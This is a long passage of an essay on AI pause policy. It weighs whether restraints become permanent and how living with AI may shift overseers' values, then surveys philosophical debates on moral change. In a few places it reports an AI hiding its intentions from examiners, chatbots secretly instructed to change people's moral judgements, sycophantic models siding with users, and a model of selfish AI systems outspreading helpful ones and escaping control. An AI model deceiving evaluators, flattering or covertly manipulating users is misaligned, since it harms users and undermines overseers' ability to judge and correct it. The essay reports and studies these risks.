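He expects a temporary AI pause to be extended by default, mainly because nobody knows how to prove that a system is safe. If an AI could hide its intentions from its examiners, a requirement to prove safety might go unmet for decades. Ending a pause might also look more dangerous the longer it had lasted, because developers could suddenly use all the computing power that had built up. People who never shared the original concern about safety might defend the pause for other reasons, such as protecting jobs.

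The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a similar fear. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. Several could do damage even if no pause followed. Campaigners might be discredited if their warnings were ignored and no catastrophe came, or some might turn violent. Their campaign could also intensify the race between states, or lead AI companies to unite in defense and sideline safety researchers.

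Bostrom worries that a pause might come too early, leaving people unwilling to try again when it mattered. It might produce paperwork instead of safety, or drive the work to less scrupulous countries. An exemption for national security could move AI into the military, and parties to a treaty might cheat or accuse each other of cheating. He also worries about recession, pessimism, longer exposure to dangers that better AI could have reduced, an enforcement apparatus that turns totalitarian, and a sudden leap in capabilities when the pause ends. Finally, he worries about a brief pause that "calcifies into a de facto permaban".

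Bostrom describes in a footnote how a delay could become permanent without any change in values. Suppose that the officials in charge are always around 45 and healthy. In 2030 they have time to wait for a safer system, so they delay until 2055. By then they have retired, and a new group of healthy 45-year-olds sees the same advantage in waiting until 2080. If this continues, superintelligence never arrives. The pattern is most likely to persist when each new group closely resembles the first. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this in a world of many developers, but he is more worried about an international body with broad discretion over timing.

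Bostrom expects some kinds of pause to be more likely than others to become permanent. If the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer than it should, particularly if it comes from a mass movement that stigmatises the technology rather than from officials weighing practical risks. A tightly enforced global ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere.

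The whaling and recombinant DNA cases fit this quite well. A worldwide popular campaign preceded the whaling moratorium, whereas biologists designed the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research for themselves. Japan also spent three decades hunting whales under a clause meant for research, a problem close to Bostrom's worry about exemptions.

Barnett's examples do not fit neatly into his two categories. He counts the nuclear powers' 1958 moratorium on testing among those that became permanent, but it collapsed in 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The treaty followed in 1963 and allowed underground tests. Germany decided in 2002 to phase out nuclear power and in 2010 only postponed the closures, so its 2011 decision was partly a return to the earlier plan.

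### Or would it erode?

Barnett also gives reasons to think a long pause would fail. A country that defied the pause and built advanced AI could become enormously rich. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even if a ban made hardware about ten times as expensive, further progress could cancel the increase within a decade. Barnett estimates that developers might eventually train human-level AI with around 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. He concludes that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, and that the distrust it created might outlast it. He compares this to East Germany, where decades of communist rule still influence how people vote.

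These arguments against a pause are compatible with the claim that it would become permanent, because a ban can last indefinitely in law without stopping everyone in practice. For most of its forty years, the whaling moratorium has stayed in force while some whaling continued. This was tolerable because three countries' catches don't undo the protection of whales elsewhere. Exceptions on the same scale might defeat a restraint on AI, since a single developer of superintelligence could cause the catastrophe that everyone else was trying to avoid.

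Serious pressure on the embryo limit began only when researchers could grow embryos for nearly as long as it allowed, more than thirty years after Warnock's report. An AI restraint would block valuable work from its first day, so the pressure would start at once. But the embryo limit has survived ten years of such pressure, partly because it stays in force unless Parliament passes an act to change it. An MP quoted in Westminster Brief's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Regulation)* said in July 2025 that the government had made no firm commitment to change fertility law. Similar inertia protected the whaling moratorium, even in the year when a narrow majority wanted to end it.

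### How much the cases can tell us about AI

Three cases are too few to show how likely either outcome is. If every restraint of this kind had a 10% chance of becoming permanent, exactly one of three would become permanent 24% of the time. If the chance were 70%, this would happen 19% of the time. One permanent ban among three restraints is therefore very weak evidence for either figure over the other.

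The cases are also famous, and the limits on whaling and embryo research are famous partly because they have lasted. Restraints that governments proposed but never adopted, or abandoned within months, leave much less to study. A sample chosen for its long histories will make restraints look more durable than they are, so the prediction of permanence calls for more caution than the prediction of erosion.

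AI's commercial value is another reason for caution. By the 2000s few people in Japan still ate whale regularly, so fewer each year had a reason to fight the whaling ban. Research on embryos in their third week has not yet led to a product to sell. Recombinant DNA had the most obvious commercial promise of the three, and its rules loosened fastest. AI is more like recombinant DNA, and most proposed restraints would leave existing applications in use, so the industry would not dwindle as whaling did. But a commercially valuable technology can still stall. Nuclear power was worth a great deal, yet, as Barnett notes, its capacity in the United States has been nearly flat since 1990, although building new plants remained legal.

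Concealment is another reason a restraint on AI could be harder to sustain. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its whaling catch for decades, even though a whaling fleet is hard to hide. Embryo researchers can work in secret, but they gain little from results they can't publish, whereas a secret AI project would be useful to its owner without publication. Large data centres are easy to find at first, but inspectors will have less to look for as training gets cheaper.

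A restraint on AI is more likely to become permanent because AI is hard to test. Biologists could give mice a modified bacterium and see whether they fell ill, and the whaling scientists had a procedure for turning whale counts into catch limits. If overseers had no comparable test for superintelligence, "safe enough" would remain a matter of judgement, and a member with other reasons to keep the restraint could keep asking for one more assurance. In the whaling case, that assurance was the inspection scheme. The public statement behind the MIRI proposal requires "strong public buy-in" as well as a scientific consensus, so a public that had come to dislike superintelligence on principle could keep the ban in place whatever the scientists found.

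The restraint in MIRI's draft AI treaty would be harder to lift than the whaling moratorium but more vulnerable to a major country leaving. Blocking a change at the International Whaling Commission takes more than a quarter of the votes, but amending the draft treaty would take a consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could keep the restraint in place alone. Either could also withdraw with twelve months' notice, which would leave little restraint, whereas Japan's withdrawal from the whaling commission removed one small fleet from its control.

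## How living with AI changes the people who judge it

Throughout a slow transition, AI systems would advise the people overseeing them. Officials would use AI to draft reports, voters would ask it about politics and marriage, and children would do their homework with it. AI would therefore help shape the values of the people judging it.

Most research on AI's influence on people measures changes in opinions and habits rather than values. A conversation with an AI can change what someone thinks of a housing policy, or how they write, without changing what they consider good or right. Opinions and habits may change back within months, whereas panel studies suggest that adults' values are mostly stable.

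### Persuasion

Current AI systems are better than champion debaters at changing people's opinions by text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked participants to rate a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it with a person or an AI system, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the proposals, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

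The AI systems' advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. The systems averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a claim was false.

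When the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to an older model remained after one month, so much of the fading probably happens in the first few weeks. The 1.9 points remaining from a single conversation could still matter if people had hundreds of conversations that all pushed the same way, but nobody has tested whether such effects add up.

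AI can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions. In a test by Hackenburg and colleagues, where people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised donations by about 15 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

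*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring values. Its 53 participants, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They discussed four of these acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with one that avoided moral questions. When the first chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing.

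However, the persuading chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way whenever people repeat them. This drift would mostly have cancelled out in the comparison cases, which mixed high and low ratings. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation, but the sample was so small that the result needs repeating. The result also concerns only particular acts, and participants' views on how severely to punish those acts changed much less consistently.

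### What happens when nobody is trying to persuade

In everyday use, AI systems usually have no instructions to change anyone's mind. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether they could shift people's values anyway. In the study, 200 American adults wrote advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where one's partner doesn't want to live, and filled in a standard questionnaire about their values after each one. For the second dilemma only, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text.

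The conversations moved people's priorities towards personal interests, mainly success and power, and away from concern for others and for tradition. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. It was gone after the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. The typical participant finished the whole session in 29 minutes. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so extra thinking time may explain part of the shift.

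This looks like the wavering around settled values that the panel studies found, and it would hardly alter a voter's outlook over thirty years. It could matter more to an official who consulted an AI system just before every ruling, because she would make each ruling in the few minutes when the effect was present. She probably wouldn't notice the effect. Participants' ratings of the AI's quality, likeability and trustworthiness did not significantly predict whose priorities shifted.

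### Flattery and companionship

Chatbots often side with the person using them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 accounts of personal conflicts in which users of an online forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI system that was either flattering or not. Those who got the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the system more and were more eager to use it again. The version of the work that Cheng and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* included three experiments with a total of 2,405 people.

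These measurements came straight after the conversation or reading. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people for three weeks in one of its five studies. Flattery kept making them feel good in the moment, but they became no humbler about their own opinions and no closer to the people in their lives. None of this shows a change in general values, though willingness to admit fault is close to being one. An overseer who asks a flattering system whether her decision was fair will probably hear that it was. Companies have a commercial reason to keep the flattery because users prefer it.

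Evidence on companionship is harder to interpret. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, in which the kind of chatbot use people were assigned made no significant difference to their loneliness or emotional dependence. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but they may have used it more because they were lonely.

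Young people confide in AI most readily. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of people under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice, and 30% of teenagers had turned to it instead of a person for serious conversations. *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports a Pew Research Center finding that 12% of American teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or guidance. The surveys asked different questions, so these figures don't show a trend.

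Companionship might eventually change views on whether AI deserves moral concern. In the 2023 round of the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey, about one in five American adults believed that some existing AI was sentient, or able to feel. While 38% would support legal rights for sentient AI, 69% wanted to ban it. Moral concern for AI had risen since 2021. Colombatto and Fleming (2024) found that people who used ChatGPT more often were more inclined to credit it with experiences, although this too is only a correlation. Even if the facts about AI sentience were settled, what people owed a sentient AI would be a question of value. Overseers who felt they owed AI systems something might judge restraints on those systems differently.

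Researchers cannot yet detect a generational change in these attitudes by comparing age groups. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so children who were under ten then are still too young to vote. A gap between today's young and old adults could come from differences in how much they use AI, or it could close as the young grow older.

### Losing the ability to judge without AI

Reliance on AI can weaken the skills that overseers need to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Working without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload might explain part of the fall.

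An evaluator who always uses AI to look for faults in other AI systems could lose the ability to spot what her tools miss. Politicians might come to depend on AI in a similar way. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud predicted that they would gradually become "passthroughs" for systems like ChatGPT. He thinks this might improve their work at first, since good politicians already rely heavily on advisers. This reliance is a habit, but it may change people's values if they can no longer imagine ending it and stop objecting to it.

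### Do people who use AI grow more alike?

If millions of people consult the same few models, those people might come to speak and think more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that writers who received story ideas from AI wrote stories that were rated better but were more similar to one another. Yakura and colleagues examined a large collection of recorded talks and found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", became more common in speech after its release.

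Other studies have looked for convergence and not found it. Rahman and colleagues found that participants reused words and ideas from their own conversations, but the advice of those who had used the same model did not become detectably more alike. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) used chat logs to show that a typical user settles into two to four ways of phrasing requests within about five sessions, and that these ways differ between users. Mixing people and AI systems may also preserve variety. According to *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), AI-only groups lost diversity when they revised stories, while mixed groups balanced creativity and diversity better.

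### The feedback loop

Companies train models on what people write and on which answers people prefer. If earlier models have influenced those people, each new model learns partly from views its predecessors helped shape. This is a problem for any AI system meant to follow its overseers' current values. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could leave a population stuck with a narrow set of views without anyone planning it.

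In their mathematical model, an AI system and its users are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user takes noisy measurements. The AI system combines the users' beliefs and tells them the result, and they combine it with their own measurements. Their mistake is to treat the answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the system. Let *n* be the number of users, *λ*<sub>1</sub> the weight that the AI system gives each user's belief, and *λ*<sub>2</sub> the weight that each user gives its answer. Each trip around the loop then multiplies the echo of old evidence by:

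*nλ*<sub>1</sub>*λ*<sub>2</sub>

With 50 users and both weights at 0.1, the multiplier is 0.5. Each echo is half as strong as the one before (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …), so the group counts each piece of evidence about twice, but new measurements still lead it to the truth. With 200 users, the multiplier is 2. After ten trips, the echo of an early measurement is about a thousand times as strong as the measurement itself, and later evidence can't outweigh it. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the right answer if the multiplier stays above 1.

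The proof doesn't show how far wrong the group will be. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI system discovers, and people may trust an answer less when it comes from a larger crowd. Questions about values, unlike the quantity in the model, may have no correct answer. Double counting could still make a moral opinion look more widely shared than it is, and people who care what others think might then adopt it.

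A simulation reproduced the loop in ordinary language. A small language model played 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority about four disputed questions, such as whether population decline is good for the young. The authority, played by the same model, only summarised what the 100 already thought. On all four questions, their views converged near one extreme. But the researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so real people might not behave like this.

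Qiu and colleagues then looked for the effect in 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured the diversity of the concepts people mentioned, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. It turned downwards after each of three model updates, although some other measures of diversity gave weaker or conflicting results. When the researchers followed the heaviest 1% of users individually, all six measures indicated less diversity after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

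They call this early-stage evidence, since something else may have changed around the same dates. The data also cover only what people brought up with a chatbot, not what they believed. Someone who starts asking it only about tax forms may have the same moral views as before. The evidence that people are converging is therefore stronger for what they write with AI than for what they value.

### Culture that no longer needs people

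*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, extends the concern to culture. Until now, stories, customs and ideologies have needed people to remember them and pass them on. Ideas that badly harmed their followers tended to die out, which kept culture roughly compatible with human needs, though with terrible exceptions. If AI systems increasingly write, select and pass on ideas, some of those ideas could spread without being good for people or even interesting to them. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

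Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, gave Wiblin an example of where this could lead. A family lives comfortably on an acre of land and takes no part in an economy run by machines. The rest of society comes to see the family's life as "criminally decadent", because the same resources could support millions of virtual beings that it considers more deserving. In this story, people lose their claim to resources because moral opinion changes, even though no AI system disobeys its instructions.

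Wiblin objected that if people owned the AI systems, they would receive the profits and end up with more power than before. Duvenaud replied that English aristocrats had owned the land and had political connections, yet mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. He conceded that he had no conclusive argument that people would lose their share. Wiblin also suggested that a future shaped by machines might be good even if no human endorsed it, for instance if the machines had experiences of their own. Duvenaud answered that people should keep control so they can decide whether they want such a future.

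Few measurements support the cultural argument so far. Printing and broadcasting also helped harmful ideas spread, but people remained the audience and could stop listening. For most of a slow transition, people would still vote and buy things, so companies would have a reason to make what people want. The argument is more persuasive for a later period, when machines might produce most culture for other machines.

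### Many generations of AI in one human lifetime

AI systems also change much faster than the people who oversee them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, count each cycle of training and deployment as one AI generation. At three months to a year per cycle, 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation.

Their model treats AI systems as a population under natural selection, in which the systems that spread fastest become the most common, whether or not anyone intends this. Helping people takes resources that a system could have used to spread, so helpful systems can keep their share of the population only if people favour them, for instance by restoring them first after a widespread failure. If people stop doing this and no longer control which systems spread, even a small disadvantage adds up. When helpfulness reduces a system's growth by 5%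 in each generation, the ratio of helpful to selfish systems falls to about 8% of its original value after 50 AI generations (0.95<sup>50</sup>). Selection can also be slower. In simulations where people still favoured helpful systems, the population typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to get close to its final mix.

An appendix applies the same reasoning to people. Being able to manage without AI is costly in normal times but valuable when AI fails. In the model, the share of people that selection keeps independent of AI is:

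independent share = chance of at least one AI failure per human generation ÷ cost of independence

The share cannot exceed 100%. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, independence reduces a person's reproductive success by 30%, each AI generation has a 0.2% chance of a serious failure, and at least 40% of people must stay independent to keep AI systems under effective control. The table extends this example to different numbers of AI generations. Six generations would mean a new one every five years for thirty years, a pace that strict restraint might allow.

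| AI generations per human generation | Chance of at least one failure | Share of people who stay independent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | 4% |
| 25 | 5% | 16% |
| 64 | 12% | 40% |
| 120 | 21% | 71% |

On these assumptions, slowing AI down would leave people more dependent on it, because they would see fewer failures. This holds only if failures come with new AI models. If they came with years of use, releasing models more slowly would make no difference. Lo and Zhao's model also works through differences in how many descendants people have, and those differences could change very little in thirty years. They describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts. Still, budgets could produce a similar effect much faster, because an agency whose AI tools had worked well for twenty years would find it hard to justify paying for staff who could work without them.

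### Shifting baselines

In 1995 the biologist Daniel Pauly noticed that each generation of fisheries scientists judged the decline of fish stocks against what they had seen at the start of their own careers. Since each generation started from a lower point, none saw the full loss. He called this the shifting baseline syndrome. Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) found the same pattern among fishers in the Gulf of California, where old fishers named five times as many depleted species as young ones.

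A single person's baseline can also shift within a few years. Moore and colleagues (2019) used Twitter posts to estimate when Americans find the weather remarkable, and concluded that people compare it with the weather of roughly the last two to eight years. A founder who stayed in her post throughout a period of restraint might therefore get used to conditions that would have alarmed her at the start.

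A shifting baseline can look like value change even when the underlying value stays the same. Suppose officials each serve for ten years, and all believe AI should not take over hospital decisions too quickly. Each lets AI's share of these decisions rise no more than 10 percentage points above its level when they took office. If the share starts at 10%, it could reach 40% after thirty years, although every official applied the same rule. The first officials might have seen 40% as exactly what the rule was meant to prevent, but the last ones would have started work when the share was already 30%.

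The comparison with fish is limited because fewer fish is plainly a loss, whereas people who grow up with a technology sometimes find that their grandparents' fears were groundless. A shifted baseline shows only that newcomers are comparing the present with a different past.

### What going slowly would change

In a slow transition, people at any given date would be living with weaker AI systems than they would otherwise have had. But by the time superintelligence arrived, they would have lived with AI for longer, and more of them would have grown up with it. People who were under ten when ChatGPT appeared will start turning 18 at the end of 2030. If about one-sixtieth of the adult population turns over each year, they and those born later will make up almost none of the electorate then, about 17% at the end of 2040, and half at the end of 2060. Plan A moves superintelligence from 2030 to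 2040, so roughly one in six of the voters judging it would have grown up with chatbots.

Weaker systems would protect people somewhat from relying on AI, because people can't hand over work AI can't do. They would protect people much less from being persuaded by AI, because MIRI's proposed halt would leave existing applications in use, and existing models already out-argue champion debaters.

But a halt would interrupt the feedback loop, because companies could no longer train large new models on people's changed views. People in 2060 might still be talking to models trained on writing from the 2020s. Those models could slow value change rather than speed it up, by passing on to each new generation the moral assumptions of the one that signed the treaty.

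## Whether value change is loss, progress or neither

Whether AI models should preserve the moral assumptions of the people who signed a treaty depends on what would otherwise replace those assumptions. The philosopher Toby Ord and the computer engineer Wei Dai think human values have slowly improved and could keep improving, while the economist Robin Hanson thinks modern cultures are drifting away from norms that work. Others worry less about the direction of change. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that even the greatest moral reforms might never have happened, and the writer C. S. Lewis feared that one generation would gain the power to choose values for all the rest.

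### Change as correction

In *The Long Reflection*, an excerpt from his book *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) proposes a plan for humanity in three stages. People first reduce the risk of destroying themselves to a low and stable level. Then they spend a long time working out what they want, which he calls the long reflection. They take steps they can't reverse, such as redesigning human biology, only after that. Ord concedes that it can be hard to tell from one year to the next whether things are getting better, but over centuries he sees a clear decline in persecution and intolerance, and a rise in personal freedom and political equality.

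Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, has a lower opinion of the people who would do the reflecting. He thinks humans can't safely build powerful AI, oversee it or serve as its alignment target. In his view, all their moral theories have serious problems. They are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy but don't realise it, and they care a great deal about status but rarely discuss it openly. Flattery or a plausible argument easily misleads them. More time to think won't help much if the thinkers are the problem, so Dai proposes a long effort to fix these flaws, which he warns may fail. His main reason for hope is that people have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress on them over a very long period, and might continue if nobody gains the power to disrupt that progress.

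In a comment on Dai's post, Ord replied that the two ideas are parts of the same thing. He too is counting on the messy improvement that comes from philosophy, politics, religion and civil society. He is wary of giving the process a formal structure, because that might make it easier to get stuck. Ideally, he would let it run for thousands of years.

Ord and Dai still disagree about Ord's proposal to make humanity safe first and reflect afterwards. Dai doubts that people this flawed can make themselves safe, since they might settle on bad values early or stop too soon out of overconfidence. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. His view seems optimistic, given the evidence that people are poor judges of how much their own values have changed.

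Both men also measure past progress by present values. Someone who cared most about piety and obedience could look at the same centuries and see a decline. Another commenter on Dai's post thought the progress was easy to explain and not very deep, arguing that machines made slaves less useful to the rich and cameras made public cruelty more damaging to a reputation, while most people who say they oppose cruelty to animals still pay for it. If that is right, much of the improvement depends on incentives, which AI could change.

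Even if Ord and Dai are right about the long run, a thirty-year restraint may be too short to benefit from the trend. Suppose that values improve by an average of 0.1 points a year on some agreed scale, and move up or down at random by about 2 points a year. The chance that values are better than at the start is only about 61% after thirty years, and takes 400 years to reach 84%. Nobody has measured these rates, but if progress is clear over centuries and hard to see from year to year, the yearly trend must be small compared with the yearly fluctuations.

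### Change as decay

Hanson, in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, bases his pessimism on how norms evolve. One person can try out a new song or tool, and others will copy it if they like it. A new norm about marriage or authority is much harder for one person to try out, because people who live together need to share such norms. Hanson thinks these norms improve mainly through competition between whole cultures, in which some grow or win imitators and others shrink.

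Hanson thinks cultural selection has weakened over the last few centuries. Cultures have become more alike, so there is less variety to select from. Selection pressure is lower, so a culture with harmful norms is less likely to die out. Norms also change faster within each culture, whether or not the change is useful. The main symptom he identifies is falling fertility, which he expects to shrink the population and eventually stop innovation. He estimates that there is a little over half a century of progress left, at past rates. He describes this cultural drift as plausible but not obvious.

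Hanson thinks AI could restore competition between cultures. People could copy digital minds so quickly that wages would fall to subsistence level, and poverty, disease and war could then destroy badly adapted cultures again. But if people strictly control AI systems' values, those systems may never form separate cultures, which he considers a neglected downside of AI safety work.

Hanson fears a loss of cultural fitness, which isn't the same as goodness. Slaveholding empires lasted for centuries, so a norm can help a culture spread while being terrible for many of the people in it. Selection between cultures also works by letting some of them fail, along with everyone in them. The evidence on cultural variety is mixed. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries have moved apart since 1981 on most of the value questions they studied, although neighbouring countries have become more alike.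 This doesn't refute Hanson, because he compares the present with a much earlier period. His argument does identify a problem with a global restraint on AI, which is that if every major power follows the same policy, no competitor's success could show that the policy is failing.

Hanson is also a leading critic of the long reflection. He quotes proposals for it to last anywhere from centuries to millions of years. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), he argues that many small choices add up within decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse, and that preventing all such change for centuries would take something close to a world government. He also argues that people would get used to a static world and many would come to see it as ideal. If a small group could veto ending the reflection, it might last forever.

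*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restricting physical progress could weaken people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. The article is a stress test of the long reflection, including the ways people might implement it badly. Hanson made a similar point in a debate that Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. He said that if people in 1960 had spent twenty years thinking about computers before building any, they probably wouldn't have come up with much.

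Ord considers this an attack on a straw man. He says that he and MacAskill want only to delay radical steps such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, not to ban all new technology. People could keep developing narrower and safer tools in the meantime. This largely removes the need for a government that stops all change, but it also means that values would keep changing during the reflection for reasons unrelated to it. People could also still grow attached to the restraint itself, as Australia came to oppose commercial whaling regardless of how many whales there were.

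### Could the abolition of slavery have failed?

The abolition of slavery is the standard example of moral progress. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that we should take seriously the possibility that abolition wasn't inevitable, and that widespread legal slavery could have survived to the present.

The main alternative is the historian Eric Williams's 1944 argument that Britain abandoned its slave system largely because its Caribbean colonies had become less profitable. Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that British slavery was at the height of its potential when Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807, and that public pressure forced the government to act against the country's economic interests. MacAskill adds that when Parliament freed most of the empire's slaves in 1833, it paid their owners the equivalent of 40% of the Treasury's annual spending.

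The historian Christopher Brown, whose work MacAskill relies on, told the nonprofit 80,000 Hours that he knew of no slaveholders in the Americas who had given up slavery because it was no longer profitable. He accepted that slavery had weakened in some colonies, such as Barbados. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books suggested that Drescher should have distinguished more clearly between the plantations' profits and deeper problems in the colonies, but agreed that he had undercut a vital part of Williams's case. Petley describes newer research that has reopened the debate about when and why the planters declined.

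Slavery could still have been bound to end for other reasons. The historian David Eltis thinks the spread of liberal ideas made abolition very likely, because people who believed in equal rights came under pressure to be consistent. Brown is sceptical, because legal thinkers from Roman times to the Middle Ages had held that slavery violated natural law, yet nobody had organised a movement to end it everywhere. He thinks such a movement was unlikely to emerge in the late eighteenth century, but once it did, laws against slavery became far more likely.

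Brown's explanation centres on the American Revolution, which made slavery a political issue and left Britons asking what their empire was for. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, describes how the cause then became useful to groups such as evangelicals, who wanted to make piety fashionable, and Quakers, who wanted to strengthen their identity. An article on the history website Bunk instead credits the Haitian Revolution with bringing about abolition, and criticises many historians for ignoring Williams's evidence for this. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown now gives a little more weight to new ways of thinking about morality and emotion than he did in his book.

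Wyman-McCarthy says nearly all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery wasn't inevitable, but he notes that Brown stresses the unusual historical moment, while MacAskill stresses the choices activists made. People who want to influence values on purpose have more reason for hope on MacAskill's account, because on Brown's they also need luck with their timing.

In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin asked whether growing wealth would have turned people against slavery anyway, as Inglehart's work on security and self-expression might suggest. Brown rejected this, pointing out that the wealthiest European nations of the eighteenth century were deeply committed to slavery. He thought that antislavery also helped change other values, since the movement helped start the campaign for women's rights. The example of those wealthy nations isn't decisive, because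 Inglehart's theory concerns people who grow up taking survival for granted, and few people in those nations did.

Abolition spread around the world in essentially a single wave, so there are no independent cases to show how often it would have happened. But even if it depended on luck, it could still have been an improvement, just as a proof found by accident is no less valid. The history does undermine the idea that values will improve if people simply wait.

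### One generation's power over the next

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), Lewis argued that power over nature is always power that some people have over others, including the power of earlier generations over later ones. He worried that if one generation learned to shape human character at will, everyone born afterwards would live by its choices. Better machines wouldn't make later generations freer, because their ancestors would already have decided what they would want to do with the machines.

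Parents and teachers have always shaped the young. Lewis thought they had usually done so under a moral law that also bound them, which he called the Tao. He compared them to grown birds teaching young ones to fly. His imagined "Conditioners" would no longer believe in such a law. They would shape the young for purposes the young know nothing about, as a poultry-keeper does with chickens.

Lewis did allow for moral change from within a tradition, when a reformer shows that a rule conflicts with something its defenders consider more fundamental. Abolition partly fits this, since campaigners appealed to the Gospel, which many slaveholders also professed. But Christian theologians had defended slavery for well over a thousand years, so agreement between old traditions was a poor guide to which of their rules should be kept.

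In an essay on Lewis, Carlsmith observes that people who try to align AI could end up much like the Conditioners. They might gain lasting influence over future values, and many of them don't believe in an objective moral law. But he thinks Lewis's idea of tyranny is too broad. In his example, someone who could create either Alice, who wants only paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy, chooses Bob. Bob is glad to exist and acts for his own reasons, so nobody has enslaved him. Breaking into Alice's house and rewiring her brain to make her more like Bob would be quite different.

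On this view, cohort replacement is less troubling than some kinds of within-person change, because it mostly affects which people come to exist. Carlsmith admits that the distinction has limits. A dictator could fill the future with happy, loyal copies of himself without changing anyone's existing values. Young children also aren't fully formed like Bob or Alice, so their parents have to help create their values before the children have any settled wishes to consult.

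### If there are moral facts, and if there aren't

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. If it is correct, value change can bring people closer to the truth or take them further from it, and a whole civilisation could get worse while believing it was improving. Anti-realists deny that such truths exist. On the simplest version of their view, a change can be better or worse only by the standards of somebody's values. The overseers of 2060 might then be worse by the standards of 2030 and better by their own, with no neutral way to choose between the two sets of standards.

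Lewis thought that without objective values, all moral influence was manipulation. Carlsmith replies that this would be a reason to fear anti-realism, but not evidence that it is false. He also argues that anti-realists can care about how people's values change. His own best guess is anti-realism, and he would be happy for others to try to change his mind with thought experiments, but not by altering his brain. He adds that the existence of moral truths wouldn't make it right to brainwash people into believing them.

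Both sides therefore have reasons to care about the process. For a realist, a good process makes it more likely that people have found the truth, though it is hard to explain how anyone detects moral truths. For many anti-realists, the process is part of what makes the result better, but a good process may have more than one possible result. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that someone who sets out to learn everything still has to decide whether to start with world history, Western philosophy or Eastern philosophy, and that what she reads first will influence how she understands the rest. Similarly, the founders of a restraint may be able to accept any of several sets of values on reflection, with no fact about which set they really hold.

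### Why later approval can't settle it

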